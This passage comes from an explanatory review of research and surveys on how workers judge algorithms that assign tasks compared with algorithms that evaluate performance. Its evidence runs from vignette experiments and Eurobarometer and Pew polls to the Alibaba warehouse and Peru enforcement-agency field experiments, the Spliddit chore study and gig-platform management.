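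On that reading, an algorithm lowered people's sense of privacy by a third of a point more in evaluation than in assignment. This is the only result in the experiment that noticeably favours the common answer, but the difference isn't significant (p = .132), and the two privacy questions didn't measure the same thing very reliably.

### Why the result differs from Lee's

Pomrehn and Wehner suggest that culture may explain the difference. Lee's participants lived in the United States, which scores higher than Germany on a well-known measure of individualism. Germans may see handing out work as part of a good relationship with a supervisor, which would explain why the managers in the assignment story did so well. But Pomrehn and Wehner didn't measure individualism or ask how much human skill assignment needs. They also ran their experiment in only one country, so it can't show that the country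 is the reason for the difference.

They also point to familiarity, arguing that people have got used to AI since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, especially in online learning, while German firms rarely use it to assign work. Familiarity could explain the small gap in training. It is a less convincing explanation for assignment, which was if anything the more common use in the Joint Research Centre's survey, though the survey probably overcounted it and German workers may differ from the EU average.

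The general familiarity explanation has another problem. If ten years of news about AI made people more relaxed about all algorithms, both gaps would shrink by the same amount and $D$ would not change. To turn a large positive $D$ into a negative one, familiarity would have to increase people's comfort with evaluation much more than their comfort with assignment.

The same goes for the wording. Lee's stories referred to "an algorithm", while Pomrehn and Wehner's participants read a definition of AI. Langer and colleagues gave Lee's stories to 622 people, changing only the term for the system, and found that the term affects how people evaluate a system, including how far they trust it. A different word can therefore change a gap, but it is doubtful that it can change one gap by two points without changing the other.

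The last of Pomrehn and Wehner's explanations, that they measured different reactions than Lee did, seems the best. Lee's participants objected to algorithmic evaluation mostly because they doubted that software could judge a tone of voice, and neither creepiness nor the opportunity to perform directly measures beliefs about accuracy. An employee may think that a system gives them no chance to show their abilities and still consider its assignments fair. If this explanation is right, the two experiments don't contradict each other, and the common answer holds for fairness and trust but not for every reason a worker might have to dislike an algorithm. Only an experiment that includes all of these measures could confirm that.

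Pomrehn and Wehner advise employers to introduce algorithms in training decisions before using them to assign work. That advice fits the results on opportunity to perform, where the algorithm did little harm. But an algorithm that chose people for training scored a point higher on creepiness than one that assigned work.

### Fixing the data and the result

Lee's stories didn't say how Jayln scored, and they based assignment and evaluation on different kinds of data. Bankins, Formosa and colleagues fixed both problems in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022). They wrote 24 vignettes about a fictional professional services firm, covering six decisions: hiring, training, work assignment, performance management, promotion and firing. In each, either a manager or "an AI algorithm" made the decision, and the result was either good or bad for the employee. In performance management, for example,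 the employee either got a bonus or didn't.

Every decision used four pieces of information about the employee. Three were objective, such as the number of sales, and one was subjective, such as a positive contribution to the team. This removes one of the main differences between the cases of Chris's machine parts and Jayln's voice.

The participants were 446 North American workers who had passed all 24 attention checks (another 192 hadn't). Each read up to three vignettes and imagined being the employee. They rated how far the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and respect, which is part of interactional justice. They also rated their trust, whether this was the right decision-maker, and whether they felt treated like an object.

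| Average rating | Manager, good result | Algorithm, good result | Manager, bad result | Algorithm, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional justice (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Appropriate decision-maker (1–7) | 5.49 | 4.41 | 4.55 | 3.54 |
| Dehumanisation (1–5, lower is better) | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |

These averages combine all six decisions. People preferred the manager in nearly every case, but their reactions also depended on the result. For interactional justice, the gap between manager and algorithm was 0.59 points after a good result and an insignificant 0.14 after a bad one. Workers who didn't get the bonus or the job felt about equally disrespected whether a manager or an algorithm had decided. People trusted an algorithm that gave them what they wanted (3.31) more than a manager who refused it (2.98), though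 they still felt more dehumanised by the algorithm.

Participants' written comments followed a similar pattern. When a manager decided in their favour, 7.9% of the themes in their explanations were negative about justice, compared with 33.1% when an algorithm did. People who got what they wanted from a manager mostly said that the decision was based on relevant data or that they deserved it.

Lee did not tell readers the score, and mismatched guesses about it could have inflated the evaluation gap considerably. If readers imagined a bad score from both decision-makers, the gap should have been small. But if they imagined a good score from the manager and a bad one from the algorithm, they would have been comparing something like 3.88 with 2.92. That is a gap of 0.96, instead of the 0.59 or 0.14 found when both scores were good or both were bad. Even so, mismatched guesses are unlikely to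 have created all of Lee's gap.

Only a footnote in Bankins and colleagues' paper addresses whether assignment and evaluation differ. It reports no significant differences among the six decisions in any of the four ratings. This isn't a test of $D$, because it averages the manager and algorithm versions of each decision. Assignment and evaluation could have the same average but very different gaps between the two versions.

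The footnote still provides some evidence. In Lee's data, the average of the two fairness ratings is about 6.1 for assignment and 4.8 for evaluation, because the algorithm's low rating pulls evaluation down. Bankins and colleagues had well over a hundred responses for each decision, so a difference that large would probably have shown up unless people liked managers much better as evaluators than as assigners, which would have offset the algorithm's low rating. The more natural guess is that people no longer saw evaluation by algorithm as especially bad once both decisions used the same mix of data. That would support the idea that acceptance depends on what the software measures.

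### Personnel decisions other than assigning work

Two further experiments often come up in this debate, but neither includes a scenario about assigning work. Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, studied 109 public employees in the Netherlands and 126 in the United Kingdom to find out whether the procedural justice of an algorithm's decision depends on how complex the decision is. The simple decisions concerned matters such as travel expenses, and the complex ones included performance evaluation.

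Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, a French summary of the research, describes the two designs. The Dutch employees each read a simple and a complex scenario with the same decision-maker in both: a manager, an algorithm, or a manager working with an algorithm. The British employees read scenarios with all three. Both groups rated procedural justice and explained their answers. If the Dutch employees were split equally among the three decision-makers, only about 36 read about each.

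The public employees found the procedure more just when an algorithm made simple decisions and when a manager was involved in complex ones. They said that managers can be subjective and biased about expense claims, but that evaluating someone takes emotional intelligence, which an algorithm lacks. Lee had expected concern about bias to make people favor algorithms most in evaluation, but here it did so for expenses, where there is a correct amount and a manager's discretion can only do harm.

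Nagtegaal's results therefore support half of the common answer. Evaluation by an algorithm alone does seem less just than evaluation by a manager, this time to public employees in two European countries. The experiments didn't test the other half, because working out a daily travel allowance is much simpler than deciding who works on Sunday. A roster that has to account for childcare, seniority and last month's weekends might well have counted as complex. According to Université Laval, the experiments also didn't separate technical complexity, such as the number of factors to consider, from disagreement about the right decision, and either could make people want a manager.

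Combining a manager with an algorithm did well in both kinds of decision. Nagtegaal concludes that adding an algorithm to a manager's judgment can even make a complex decision seem more just. The Université Laval summary reports only that the combination doesn't make such decisions seem less just. In either case, people object to replacing the manager, not to using software in an evaluation.

The second experiment found no effect of the type of decision. Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel (2020), in *The automation of leadership functions*, asked 333 workers to imagine a human or a computer in a leadership role, making either a "disciplinary" or a "mentoring" decision. Pomrehn and Wehner describe these as decisions about promotion and about training. Deciding on a promotion is at least close to evaluation, because someone has to judge who has earned it. But choosing who gets training allocates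 an opportunity rather than a job, and people in Pomrehn and Wehner's own experiment reacted to it quite differently from work assignment. The lack of a difference between promotion and training is therefore weak evidence about $D$.

Participants in the study by Höddinghaus and colleagues rated the computer leader higher on integrity and transparency, and the human leader higher on benevolence and adaptability. They saw no difference in the ability to process data. These perceptions predicted trust, and participants with more trust tended to see the decision as fairer.

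If people weigh these qualities differently for different tasks, the same beliefs about algorithms could produce a small gap for one task and a large one for another. A technician waiting for the next repair may care mainly about integrity, meaning that the easy repairs don't go to someone's friends. A call-centre agent who was ill for half the month needs an evaluator who can make an exception.

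## What surveys show about public attitudes to the two uses

The experiments that compare assignment with evaluation had a few hundred participants each. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular survey of public opinion, asked 26,415 people about both uses. For its *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024), interviewers spoke to randomly selected people aged 15 and over in all 27 member states, in person or by video, between 25 April and 22 May 2024. They asked how positively or negatively people saw the use of digital technologies, including AI, for eight workplace activities. The net score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative answers.

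| Use of digital technologies, including AI | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% | +42 |
| **Allocating tasks or managing schedules and shifts** | **49%** | **44%** | **+5** |
| Collecting, processing and storing workers' personal data | 44% | 49% | −5 |
| Gathering additional information on job applicants | 43% | 50% | −7 |
| Selecting job applicants | 36% | 57% | −21 |
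| **Assessing workers' performance** | **36%** | **57%** | **−21** |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% | −32 |
| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% | −62 |

Slightly more people like than dislike software that assigns work, while a clear majority dislikes software that evaluates it. The net score, which is the positive share minus the negative share, is 26 points higher for assignment. This exaggerates the contrast, because someone who is positive about one use and negative about the other counts twice. The positive share alone is 13 points higher for assignment. This means at least 13% of people were positive about assignment but not about evaluation, though the other 87% could have felt the same way about both.

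People view the use of algorithms in hiring and firing less favorably as the decision gets more serious, from gathering information on applicants to dismissing workers. They like monitoring even less than evaluation, although monitoring alone involves no decision. Some of the opposition to evaluation may therefore be opposition to the surveillance it usually requires.

The survey has no questions about human managers, so it has only two of the four cells that a proper test needs. Rearranging the definition of the task difference shows what is missing:

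$$D = (A_{\text{assign}} - A_{\text{eval}}) - (H_{\text{assign}} - H_{\text{eval}}).$$

In Eurobarometer, the share of positive answers is 13 points higher for algorithms that assign work than for algorithms that evaluate it. This gap is the first bracket. If the gap is the same when managers do these tasks, $D$ is zero.

This may explain the result in Germany, where only 23% were positive about evaluation by software and 68% were negative. That result need not contradict Pomrehn and Wehner's findings for German employees. Those employees found evaluation much creepier than assignment whoever did it, so a poll that asked them only about algorithms would have seemed to confirm the common answer.

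### The lead of assignment in different countries

| Country | Positive about assignment | Positive about evaluation | Lead of assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Austria | 56% | 33% | 23 points |
| EU average | 49% | 36% | 13 points |
| France | 35% | 26% | 9 points |
| Malta | 73% | 64% | 9 points |

The Austrian figures come from a separate Eurobarometer factsheet. With about 1,000 interviews in a country, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain why the lead is so much bigger in the Netherlands than in France.

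The common answer, that people accept algorithms that assign work but not those that evaluate it, describes the Dutch very well. It fits France and Malta much less well, because the French dislike both uses and the Maltese like both. French opinion of assignment (35% positive, 57% negative) is almost identical to opinion of evaluation in the EU as a whole. The Maltese are more positive about software that evaluates their work than the Dutch are about software that assigns it.

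Experience might explain part of this. In Malta, 28% of people who had ever had a job said that digital technologies assessed performance at their current or most recent workplace, compared with 13% in the Netherlands and Germany. People may get used to such systems, or employers may introduce them where they expect less resistance. But experience doesn't explain Dutch attitudes to assignment. Three-quarters of Dutch people who had ever had a job said that software rarely or never allocated tasks where they worked. Since 60% of the country liked the idea, many of these people must have liked it too.

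### Age and awareness

Young people were more positive about every use. Among those aged 15 to 24, 62% were positive about algorithms that assign work, compared with 40% of those aged 55 and over.

Awareness made a bigger difference. Interviewers asked employees how aware they were of their employer's use of digital technologies to manage staff. Among those who said they were aware, 63% were positive about software assigning work, compared with 36% of those who said they were not. Aware employees were also more positive about software evaluating work, but the difference was smaller, so they must have distinguished between the two uses more sharply than the others did.

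Eurobarometer compares aware and unaware people without adjusting for other differences between them, so its results don't show that employers could win acceptance by telling workers about their systems. Awareness was more common among managers (74%) than manual workers (53%), and among people with more education, people with fewer money problems and people in large workplaces. Managers, educated people and people without money problems tend to be more positive about these technologies anyway. A manager who draws up the roster with software knows about it, and probably likes it for reasons that don't apply to the people on the roster.

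Causation could also run the other way, since people who like technology are probably more likely to notice it at work. And employers may be more open about systems that treat workers well. *Digital Skills and Employer Transparency*, a January 2026 paper that applies regression analysis to the same survey, nevertheless describes the two factors in its title as drivers of positive attitudes to AI. A regression can adjust for education or job rank, but not for the quality of an employer's software, which nobody measured.

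The Dutch results are another reason to doubt that awareness by itself makes people accept evaluation by algorithms. The Dutch were the most aware in the EU, at 77%, but among the least positive about such evaluation.

Most respondents were judging systems they had never worked under. Among people who had ever had a job, 22% said that digital technologies allocated tasks at their workplace often or all the time, and 21% said that they assessed performance that often. Even these respondents may have been describing what happened to colleagues. The two figures are nearly equal, whereas assignment appeared about twice as common as evaluation in the Joint Research Centre's survey, which had no direct question about whether software scored people's work.

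### American attitudes to evaluation

An older American survey suggests that having a job or being young doesn't always make people more positive. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults online (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*). Of these, 31% favoured employers using AI to evaluate how well people do their jobs, 39% opposed it and 29% weren't sure.

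American opinion looks milder than European opinion largely because a high share of Americans said they were unsure. Eurobarometer's interviewers recorded "don't know" only if people volunteered it, and just 7% did. Among people who gave an opinion, 44% of Americans and 39% of Europeans were favourable.

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers*, a chapter of the same study, reports that people with paid work were more likely than people without it to oppose each of six kinds of AI monitoring, including performance evaluation. Adults under 65 were more opposed than older adults. In Eurobarometer, by contrast, workers and young people were more positive than non-workers and older people.

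Opinion also depended on what the AI monitors and what the employer does with the results. More people favoured than opposed AI that monitors how employees drive on company trips (43% to 34%), perhaps because bad driving can kill someone. But 61% opposed tracking workers' movements. Only 22% thought employers should use AI's analysis of people's work to decide whom to promote, and only 14% to decide whom to fire.

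People seem to worry more about surveillance by AI than about unfairness between workers. Of all respondents, 81% thought that workers would feel inappropriately watched, and 66% thought that employers would misuse the information collected. Of the 74% who considered racial or ethnic bias a problem in performance evaluations, 46% thought AI would reduce the problem and 13% thought it would make it worse. Some of those who expected an improvement still opposed using AI for promotions. Lee had expected people to find algorithmic evaluation fairer because it has no favourites, and these answers suggest that people can believe this and still not want algorithmic evaluation.

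Pew's list of uses did not include assigning work, so it can't show whether Americans would have liked that better.

### A tool that assigns work and a boss that assigns work

A more recent American poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did cover assignment. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked whether they would take a job in which an AI program was their immediate boss, assigning their tasks and setting their hours. 15% said yes and 80% said no. No more than 20% of any generation or income group said yes, and the share was 11% among white-collar workers and 16% among blue-collar workers.

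Comparing Quinnipiac's result for assignment (a net score of −65) with Pew's for evaluation (−8) is worthless because the two questions are so different. The comparison would suggest that Americans accept evaluation by AI far more readily than assignment, the reverse of the common answer. Comparing Quinnipiac's result with Eurobarometer's +5 for assignment is not much more reliable.

Eurobarometer's question about assigning tasks and schedules covers digital tools used by human managers, since it doesn't rule out a human making the final decision. Only the item about firing contains the word "automatically". Interviewers first read out a definition of digital technologies that includes smartphones, laptops and project management software. A supervisor planning shifts in an app fits that description, and a worker who likes the app would answer positively. The question also combines tasks with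 schedules, so people who like one use and dislike the other have to give a single answer for both.

Many people who approved probably imagined a human in charge. In the same survey, 74% said it would be important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work, and 49% were positive about software that assigns work. At least 23% of all respondents must therefore have held both views. That is nearly half of those who approved of such software, and the actual share could be higher.

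The European Commission's press release *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence*, published on 13 February 2025, reports majority support for using robots and AI to make decisions at work. But the closest result in the survey is that 53% agreed these technologies *can* be used to make accurate decisions, which is a belief about what they can do, not support for using them.

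Quinnipiac asked about an AI program that takes the place of a boss, who might also settle a quarrel, approve a day off or notice that someone is struggling. Supervisors usually evaluate people too, so some of the 80% may have been rejecting an AI evaluator, even though the question didn't include evaluation. The question was also about respondents' own work, and someone can think that automatic scheduling is good for businesses in general and still not want to work under it.

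Other polls also suggest that the wording matters. Workday (2025), a company that sells software for managing staff and AI agents, found that 75% of workers were comfortable teaming up with AI agents but only 30% were comfortable being managed by one. Both figures come from one survey, so differences between countries or years can't explain the gap. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* (2026) reports that 45% of the 2,900 full-time UK workers surveyed were comfortable with AI "managing or directing aspects of their work", wording that leaves room for a human manager.

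The third poll is the weakest, because readers of a technology newsletter chose whether to take part. Meyers (2026), in *85% Reject an AI Boss*, reports that 85.4% of respondents would not work for an AI boss. Another 13.4% would consider it with human oversight and a right of appeal. The newsletter had just covered an AI store manager that helped to fire an employee, which probably made the responses more negative.

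| Poll | What people had to judge | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer, EU, 2024 | Digital technologies that allocate tasks or manage schedules | 49% |
| Henley Business School, UK, 2026 | AI that manages or directs aspects of their work | 45% |
| Workday, several countries, 2025 | An AI agent that manages them | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University, US, 2026 | A job with an AI program as direct supervisor | 15% |

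Approval falls as the wording gives the software more authority, but the surveys in the table also differ in country, year and kind of respondent. American opinion of AI was getting worse at the time. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll. To measure how much the wording matters, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question about assigning work, then do the same for evaluation. People might object just as strongly to an AI boss that only assigns work as to a tool that scores their work.

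## Warehouse workers who got their tasks from a machine

Most people who answer polls about AI bosses have never had one, but a 2019 field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested something close to it. For 15 days, 25 workers got their tasks from a machine and 25 got them from a person. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, report that workers found assignment by machine fairer and worked faster under it. These workers seem to have preferred algorithmic assignment rather than just tolerated it.

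The workers were warehouse pickers, whose lists typically have about 20 items. According to McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, some lists have heavier items or involve longer walks, so pickers care about who gets which. A bad list took more effort but didn't reduce their pay, because they earned an hourly wage.

### The same rule behind both

Half of the pickers got each list from a human distributor, and the other half scanned a bar code with a handheld device, which showed them a list. According to Olin Business School (2021), the distributor secretly followed the same algorithm as the machine. The researchers also made sure the lists were equally difficult in both groups. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that all the pickers saw their lists on a device while collecting the goods, so the work itself was identical.

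When an employer replaces a dispatcher with software, both the decisions and who seems to make them usually change. If the software plans shorter walks, workers may be faster and happier for that reason alone. At Alibaba, the rule for assigning tasks stayed the same, so a difference between the groups had to come from who appeared to be deciding or from how pickers received their lists.

Pickers who got their tasks from a machine rated the process as fairer than the other group did, by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations depending on the analysis. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of one standard deviation means the average picker in the machine group found the process fairer than about 84% of pickers in the other group did.

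Pickers in the machine group were also 17.86% more efficient, measured by the number of items on each list and the time spent on it. The gain was 15.56% after adjusting for the workers' demographics, the time of day and the actual workload. At that adjusted rate, a 20-minute list would take a little over 17 minutes. The benefits persisted beyond the first day, so they weren't just a reaction to new technology.

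The human–algorithm gap for assignment, $G_{\text{assign}}$, was therefore about −1 standard deviation. In Lee's factory story it was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the manager's favour. Bai and colleagues didn't test evaluation by a person or a machine, so their experiment can't give a task difference. But with an assignment gap this negative, $D$ would be positive unless pickers also preferred a machine evaluator to a human one by at least as much.

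### Why a machine might seem fairer

Bai and colleagues attribute the result to pickers' suspicions of favouritism. A picker who gets three heavy lists in a row from a human distributor may suspect that the distributor is saving the easy ones for friends. The distributor can deny this but can't easily disprove it. A picker who gets the same three lists by scanning a bar code will probably put it down to bad luck. On this account, the machine doesn't have to treat people more equally than the distributor does, as long as it makes equal treatment easier to believe.

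This is bias suppression, one of Leventhal's criteria. It mattered little in Lee's call-centre story, where participants doubted that software could judge a call. Handing out pick lists raises no such doubt, because it doesn't require understanding the picker. A person who used their own judgment to hand them out would add little except bias. The public employees in Nagtegaal's study took a similar view of travel expenses.

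The experiment offers some support for this explanation. Productivity rose most among pickers who said they were sensitive to fairness at work, and it also rose more among those who cared more about how difficult their lists were. If the gain came only from the convenience of scanning a bar code, these pickers would have no obvious reason to benefit more. However, dividing 50 people into subgroups leaves very few in each, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

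A laboratory experiment by Abraham and Krcal (2026), in *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted*, supports the idea more directly. Two workers shared responsibility for a manager's earnings, and either the manager or a random device decided which of them had more. Responsibility did not affect the workers' own wages, but those with less of it made less effort if the manager had chosen this. Being chosen for more responsibility raised effort, but the effect was smaller and less robust.

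If the same asymmetry held in a warehouse, suspected favouritism in assigning tasks would lower average picking speed, because pickers who felt slighted would slow down more than pickers who felt favoured would speed up. The experiment shows that people can react to the intention behind an assignment even when the assignment leaves them no worse off. However, it used a random device rather than a management algorithm, and it assigned responsibility for someone's earnings rather than a heavy pick list.

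The explanation also implies that the machine's advantage depends on how much pickers trust the person who would otherwise assign their tasks. Pickers who trusted their distributor completely would gain little from getting their tasks through a bar code instead.

### How far to trust the result

The obvious weakness is the sample. The researchers recorded 4,486 pick lists, which sounds like plenty, but that is about 90 for each picker, and a fast picker is likely to be fast on most of them. The comparison is really between two groups of about 25 people. The fairness result rests on only 108 daily questionnaires, or about two per picker. Counting each picker once, and assuming they all answered, gives a standard error of roughly

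$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{25}} \approx 0.28$$

standard deviations. The true difference could then plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 1.5. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference in this direction, but the experiment doesn't measure its size well.

The 15.56% productivity figure is less precise than it looks. If the standard deviation of the pickers' normal speeds is 20% of the average, which is only a guess, the plausible range is about 5% to 27%. Bai and colleagues replicated their main results in a second field experiment with different warehouse workers, which is a better reason to believe them than any calculation from the first 50 workers.

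A harder problem is that both groups may have been working in a new way. According to UCLA Anderson Review, pickers at this warehouse had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. If so, the distributor was as new to them as the machine, and they may have resented being handed lists they used to pick up themselves. The machine might have made people work faster than before, or the distributor might have made them work more slowly. Without a third group that kept using the pile, we can't tell which, so an employer who replaces a pile of paper with a scanner can't count on a 16% gain.

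Olin Business School instead says that people used to distribute the lists in Alibaba's warehouses. Both accounts could be true, since Alibaba has many warehouses. Where a person has always handed out the work, the experiment is a much better guide to the effect of switching to a machine.

The distributor may also have annoyed people for reasons unrelated to favouritism, such as being slow or rude. An ordinary supervisor might let two pickers swap lists, or give someone an easy one after a hard morning, but this distributor had to stick to the algorithm's choice and couldn't tell the pickers why.

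Two online experiments in the United States make it less of a concern that the pickers may have disliked their human distributor. In the first, more than 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk imagined being a warehouse picker. Those who read that an algorithm had set their workload found the process fairer, although there was no real distributor to dislike. The second experiment had similar results. Unlike the warehouse pickers, these participants had nothing at stake, so the two kinds of evidence make up for each other's main weakness. But the online experiments can't rule out that an irritating distributor accounts for some of the difference in speed.

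Fear of being watched by the machine may also have made the pickers work faster. But pickers in both groups carried devices, and fear wouldn't explain why they called the machine fairer.

The cleanest test of the favouritism explanation would add a group whose tasks come from a person who can't play favourites. *Reducing perceptions of discrimination*, a plan for an online experiment, includes such a group. A manager who knows the workers' race and gender, a manager who doesn't, or an algorithm assigns them either a harder, better-paid proofreading task or an easier one. In a warehouse, a person could hand out sealed lists from a shuffled stack. If pickers worked as fast for this person as for the machine, the benefit would come from impartiality, which the employer could get without an algorithm.

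### When it matters who gets which task

One pick list may be heavier than another, but almost any picker can do either. An employer therefore loses little by ignoring who is good at what when assigning them, but would lose a lot by doing so in many other jobs.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In the second half of 2023, the agency randomly divided its legal analysts into a group that got cases from managers, as usual, and a group that got them from an algorithm. The data cover 95 analysts and 1,405 cases against companies in eight sectors, including fishing and mining. The cases vary widely in difficulty, and the agency has to drop any that it doesn't finish by a legal deadline.

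The algorithm assigned cases using estimates of how long each would take and how much work each analyst could handle. It spread the work more evenly than managers did and was meant to get more cases finished. But analysts who got their cases from it were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time. Under managers, about 40% of cases were finished on time, so the agency lost roughly one timely completion in eight. Quality did not improve to make up for this, as fines and appeals were much the same in both groups.

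Ferreira and Cermeño León found that managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and that the algorithm ended this pattern. Managers also knew things that weren't in the agency's records, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. The algorithm had even less information than the records might have provided, because the agency ran it in June, before it had hired 34 of the 104 analysts who were due to get cases. An algorithm with better information might have done better, as might one whose choices managers could overrule.

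Unlike the Alibaba experiment, this one changed the assignments themselves, so it doesn't isolate how people react to an algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest that the more even workloads may have seemed fairer, but their administrative records don't show what the analysts thought. The experiment does show that a manager's discretion can be valuable, because a manager who is free to give easy cases to friends can also give hard cases to the people who can handle them.

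### Dividing chores by algorithm or by discussion

People can also find an algorithm less fair when they have their own preferences and a chance to negotiate. Lee and Baykal (2017) tested this at Carnegie Mellon University in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, using Spliddit, a website that divides things such as rent and chores by mathematical rules of fairness.

For chores, each Spliddit user states how many times they would do one chore to avoid doing another once. Spliddit then looks for a division in which everyone's share is equally burdensome by their own account. Suppose Ana and Ben each spread 100 points of dislike over two chores. Ana gives 70 to the dishes and 30 to mopping, and Ben does the opposite. Spliddit assigns the mopping to Ana and the dishes to Ben, so each has a burden of 30. But if the dishes take forty minutes and the mopping takes ten, Ben works four times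 as long as Ana. The division meets Spliddit's standard of fairness, but Ben may still feel cheated.

Many participants objected on such grounds. In the first study, 55 people divided rent, chores, snacks or the credit for a game, and 30% of them rated the fairness of their own result at 4 or below on a 7-point scale. About two-thirds considered an even split essential to fairness, even when an uneven one matched people's preferences better. Some would have given up part of their share to someone who needed it more, but the website could not account for this. Others entered extreme numbers to express a strong dislike, which skewed the result for the whole group.

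The second study compared the algorithm with a discussion. In 2016, 103 people in groups of two to five divided kitchen chores, such as washing dishes, mopping the floor and sorting rubbish, and then did them. Fifty people used Spliddit to divide the chores, and 53 had up to ten minutes to discuss the division. Those who had discussed it rated the fairness of their own share at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.76 for those who had used Spliddit, and doing the chores didn't change their opinions.

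This looks like the opposite of the Alibaba result, but the pickers compared a machine with a person who gave them orders, whereas Lee and Baykal's participants compared a machine with making the decision themselves. People who ended up with a tedious chore after a discussion had often volunteered for it, and one participant called the result fair for that reason. Fourteen of the 53 participants made compromises for the rest of their group, even though the groups consisted mostly of strangers. The experiment didn't test having one person assign everyone's chores, and such a person might well have seemed less fair than Spliddit.

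Participants here also mentioned favouritism, in this case people favouring themselves. In the first study, nine people thought Spliddit fairer than a discussion because it was objective. One said that people always have their own best interest in mind, "But the computer doesn't." Fourteen liked that Spliddit spared them an awkward conversation.

Discussions also suit some people better than others. In the second study, participants who tend to lead groups thought the overall division much fairer after a discussion, while those with little influence rated the two methods about the same. One participant who took the lead admitted getting first pick of the chores. Quiet workers with loud colleagues may therefore have good reason to prefer the algorithm.

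### Equal rosters and unequal lives

Shift scheduling combines the two situations, because care workers want protection from favouritism, as the pickers do, but also have preferences that matter far more than a dislike of mopping. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020) used three in-depth interviews, and a further study to validate them, to explore what healthcare workers consider fair. For the general distribution of things like free weekends, nurses took fairness to mean treating everyone equally.

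They applied a different standard to concrete decisions about who gets a particular shift off, where they thought it fair for the person with the greater need to get the day. The two standards aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a nurse can want everyone to work the same number of weekends over a year and still think that a colleague with a family funeral should get this Saturday off.

Software can count weekends easily, and nobody will suspect it of favoring a friend. It can't take the funeral into account unless someone enters it, and Lee's participants made much the same complaint about Riley's café shift. Even then, somebody has to decide whether a funeral outweighs a child's birthday. The nurses also saw being involved in the decision as central to fairness. Talking it over lets colleagues explain why they need the day, but the one who has to work on Saturday may suspect that the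 other is simply better liked, which is the problem the bar code seemed to solve.

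## Delivery and ride-hailing platforms, where assignment decides pay

In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, warehouse pickers found a machine fairer than a person, but they earned the same hourly wage whichever list they got. Delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers usually earn money per order and nothing while they wait for one. The software that assigns their work therefore largely determines their income.

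### How a score turns into orders

In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) describe how Indian platforms for rides, deliveries and home services assign work. They interviewed 16 workers and 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates, and one of the two authors used to work at such a platform. The software uses live data and past demand to try to match the number of available workers to the number of orders. A platform may consider a job fairly assigned if it is within five kilometres, but a driver cares more about how long that distance takes in traffic.

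The platform also evaluates workers continuously. It records customers' ratings and complaints, how regularly workers log in, how efficiently they travel and what share of orders they accept. Some systems automatically close a worker's account after a set number of violations, with no clear way to appeal. Platforms call this deactivation, and it amounts to dismissal.

These evaluations influence who gets the next order. Kumar and Narayanan report this for India. In *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time*, Batu, Alan and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and note that ratings, response times and acceptance rates can affect workers' access to jobs and income. The acceptance rate is an odd measure of performance because it scores workers on how they respond to assignments. A rider who turns down a long trip for little money may get fewer orders afterwards.

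Assignment also affects the score. For *Voice in the algorithmic era*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 delivery riders and drivers in China. One rider got an order that somebody else had rejected, with two minutes left to deliver it, so he was bound to be late. Another rider called the penalty for lateness "very intimidating". A driver for Didi, a ride-hailing company, cancelled an order that was more than three kilometres away and lost service points, which he blamed on a system error. He said he then had to wait longer for orders.

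A longer wait is effectively a pay cut:

$$\text{hourly income} = \frac{60}{\text{minutes waiting} + \text{minutes driving}} \times \text{pay per trip}$$

Suppose an average trip takes 20 minutes and pays 20 yuan. A driver who waits 5 minutes between trips earns 48 yuan an hour, and one who waits 10 minutes earns 40. The extra five minutes reduce the driver's hourly income by a sixth, and he may not notice that the longer wait resulted from a decision about how to assign trips.

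On a platform, a bad assignment lowers a worker's earnings within the hour and can lower the score that influences the next assignment. In a salaried job, a bad evaluation can lose someone a bonus or a promotion, but a bad assignment usually means only an unpleasant afternoon. The assignment in Lee's factory story had no stated effect on Chris's pay. Castelo and colleagues found that people trust algorithms less when the stakes are higher, which is good reason to expect more resistance to algorithmic assignment on platforms than in a factory.

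Batu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that matching and scheduling systems may mainly help with coordination, whereas evaluation, rankings and penalties control workers' behaviour more strongly. This is close to the common answer, but it is part of their theoretical model and they did not test it. The distinction is also hard to apply to a platform where one of the main consequences of a low rating is fewer orders. They analysed 10,000 online texts from gig-worker communities and platforms in 2025 and found more negative than neutral or positive sentiment. But people may post about a platform because something went wrong, and overall sentiment doesn't show whether they mind evaluation or assignment more.

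### What makes each decision seem fair to Uber drivers

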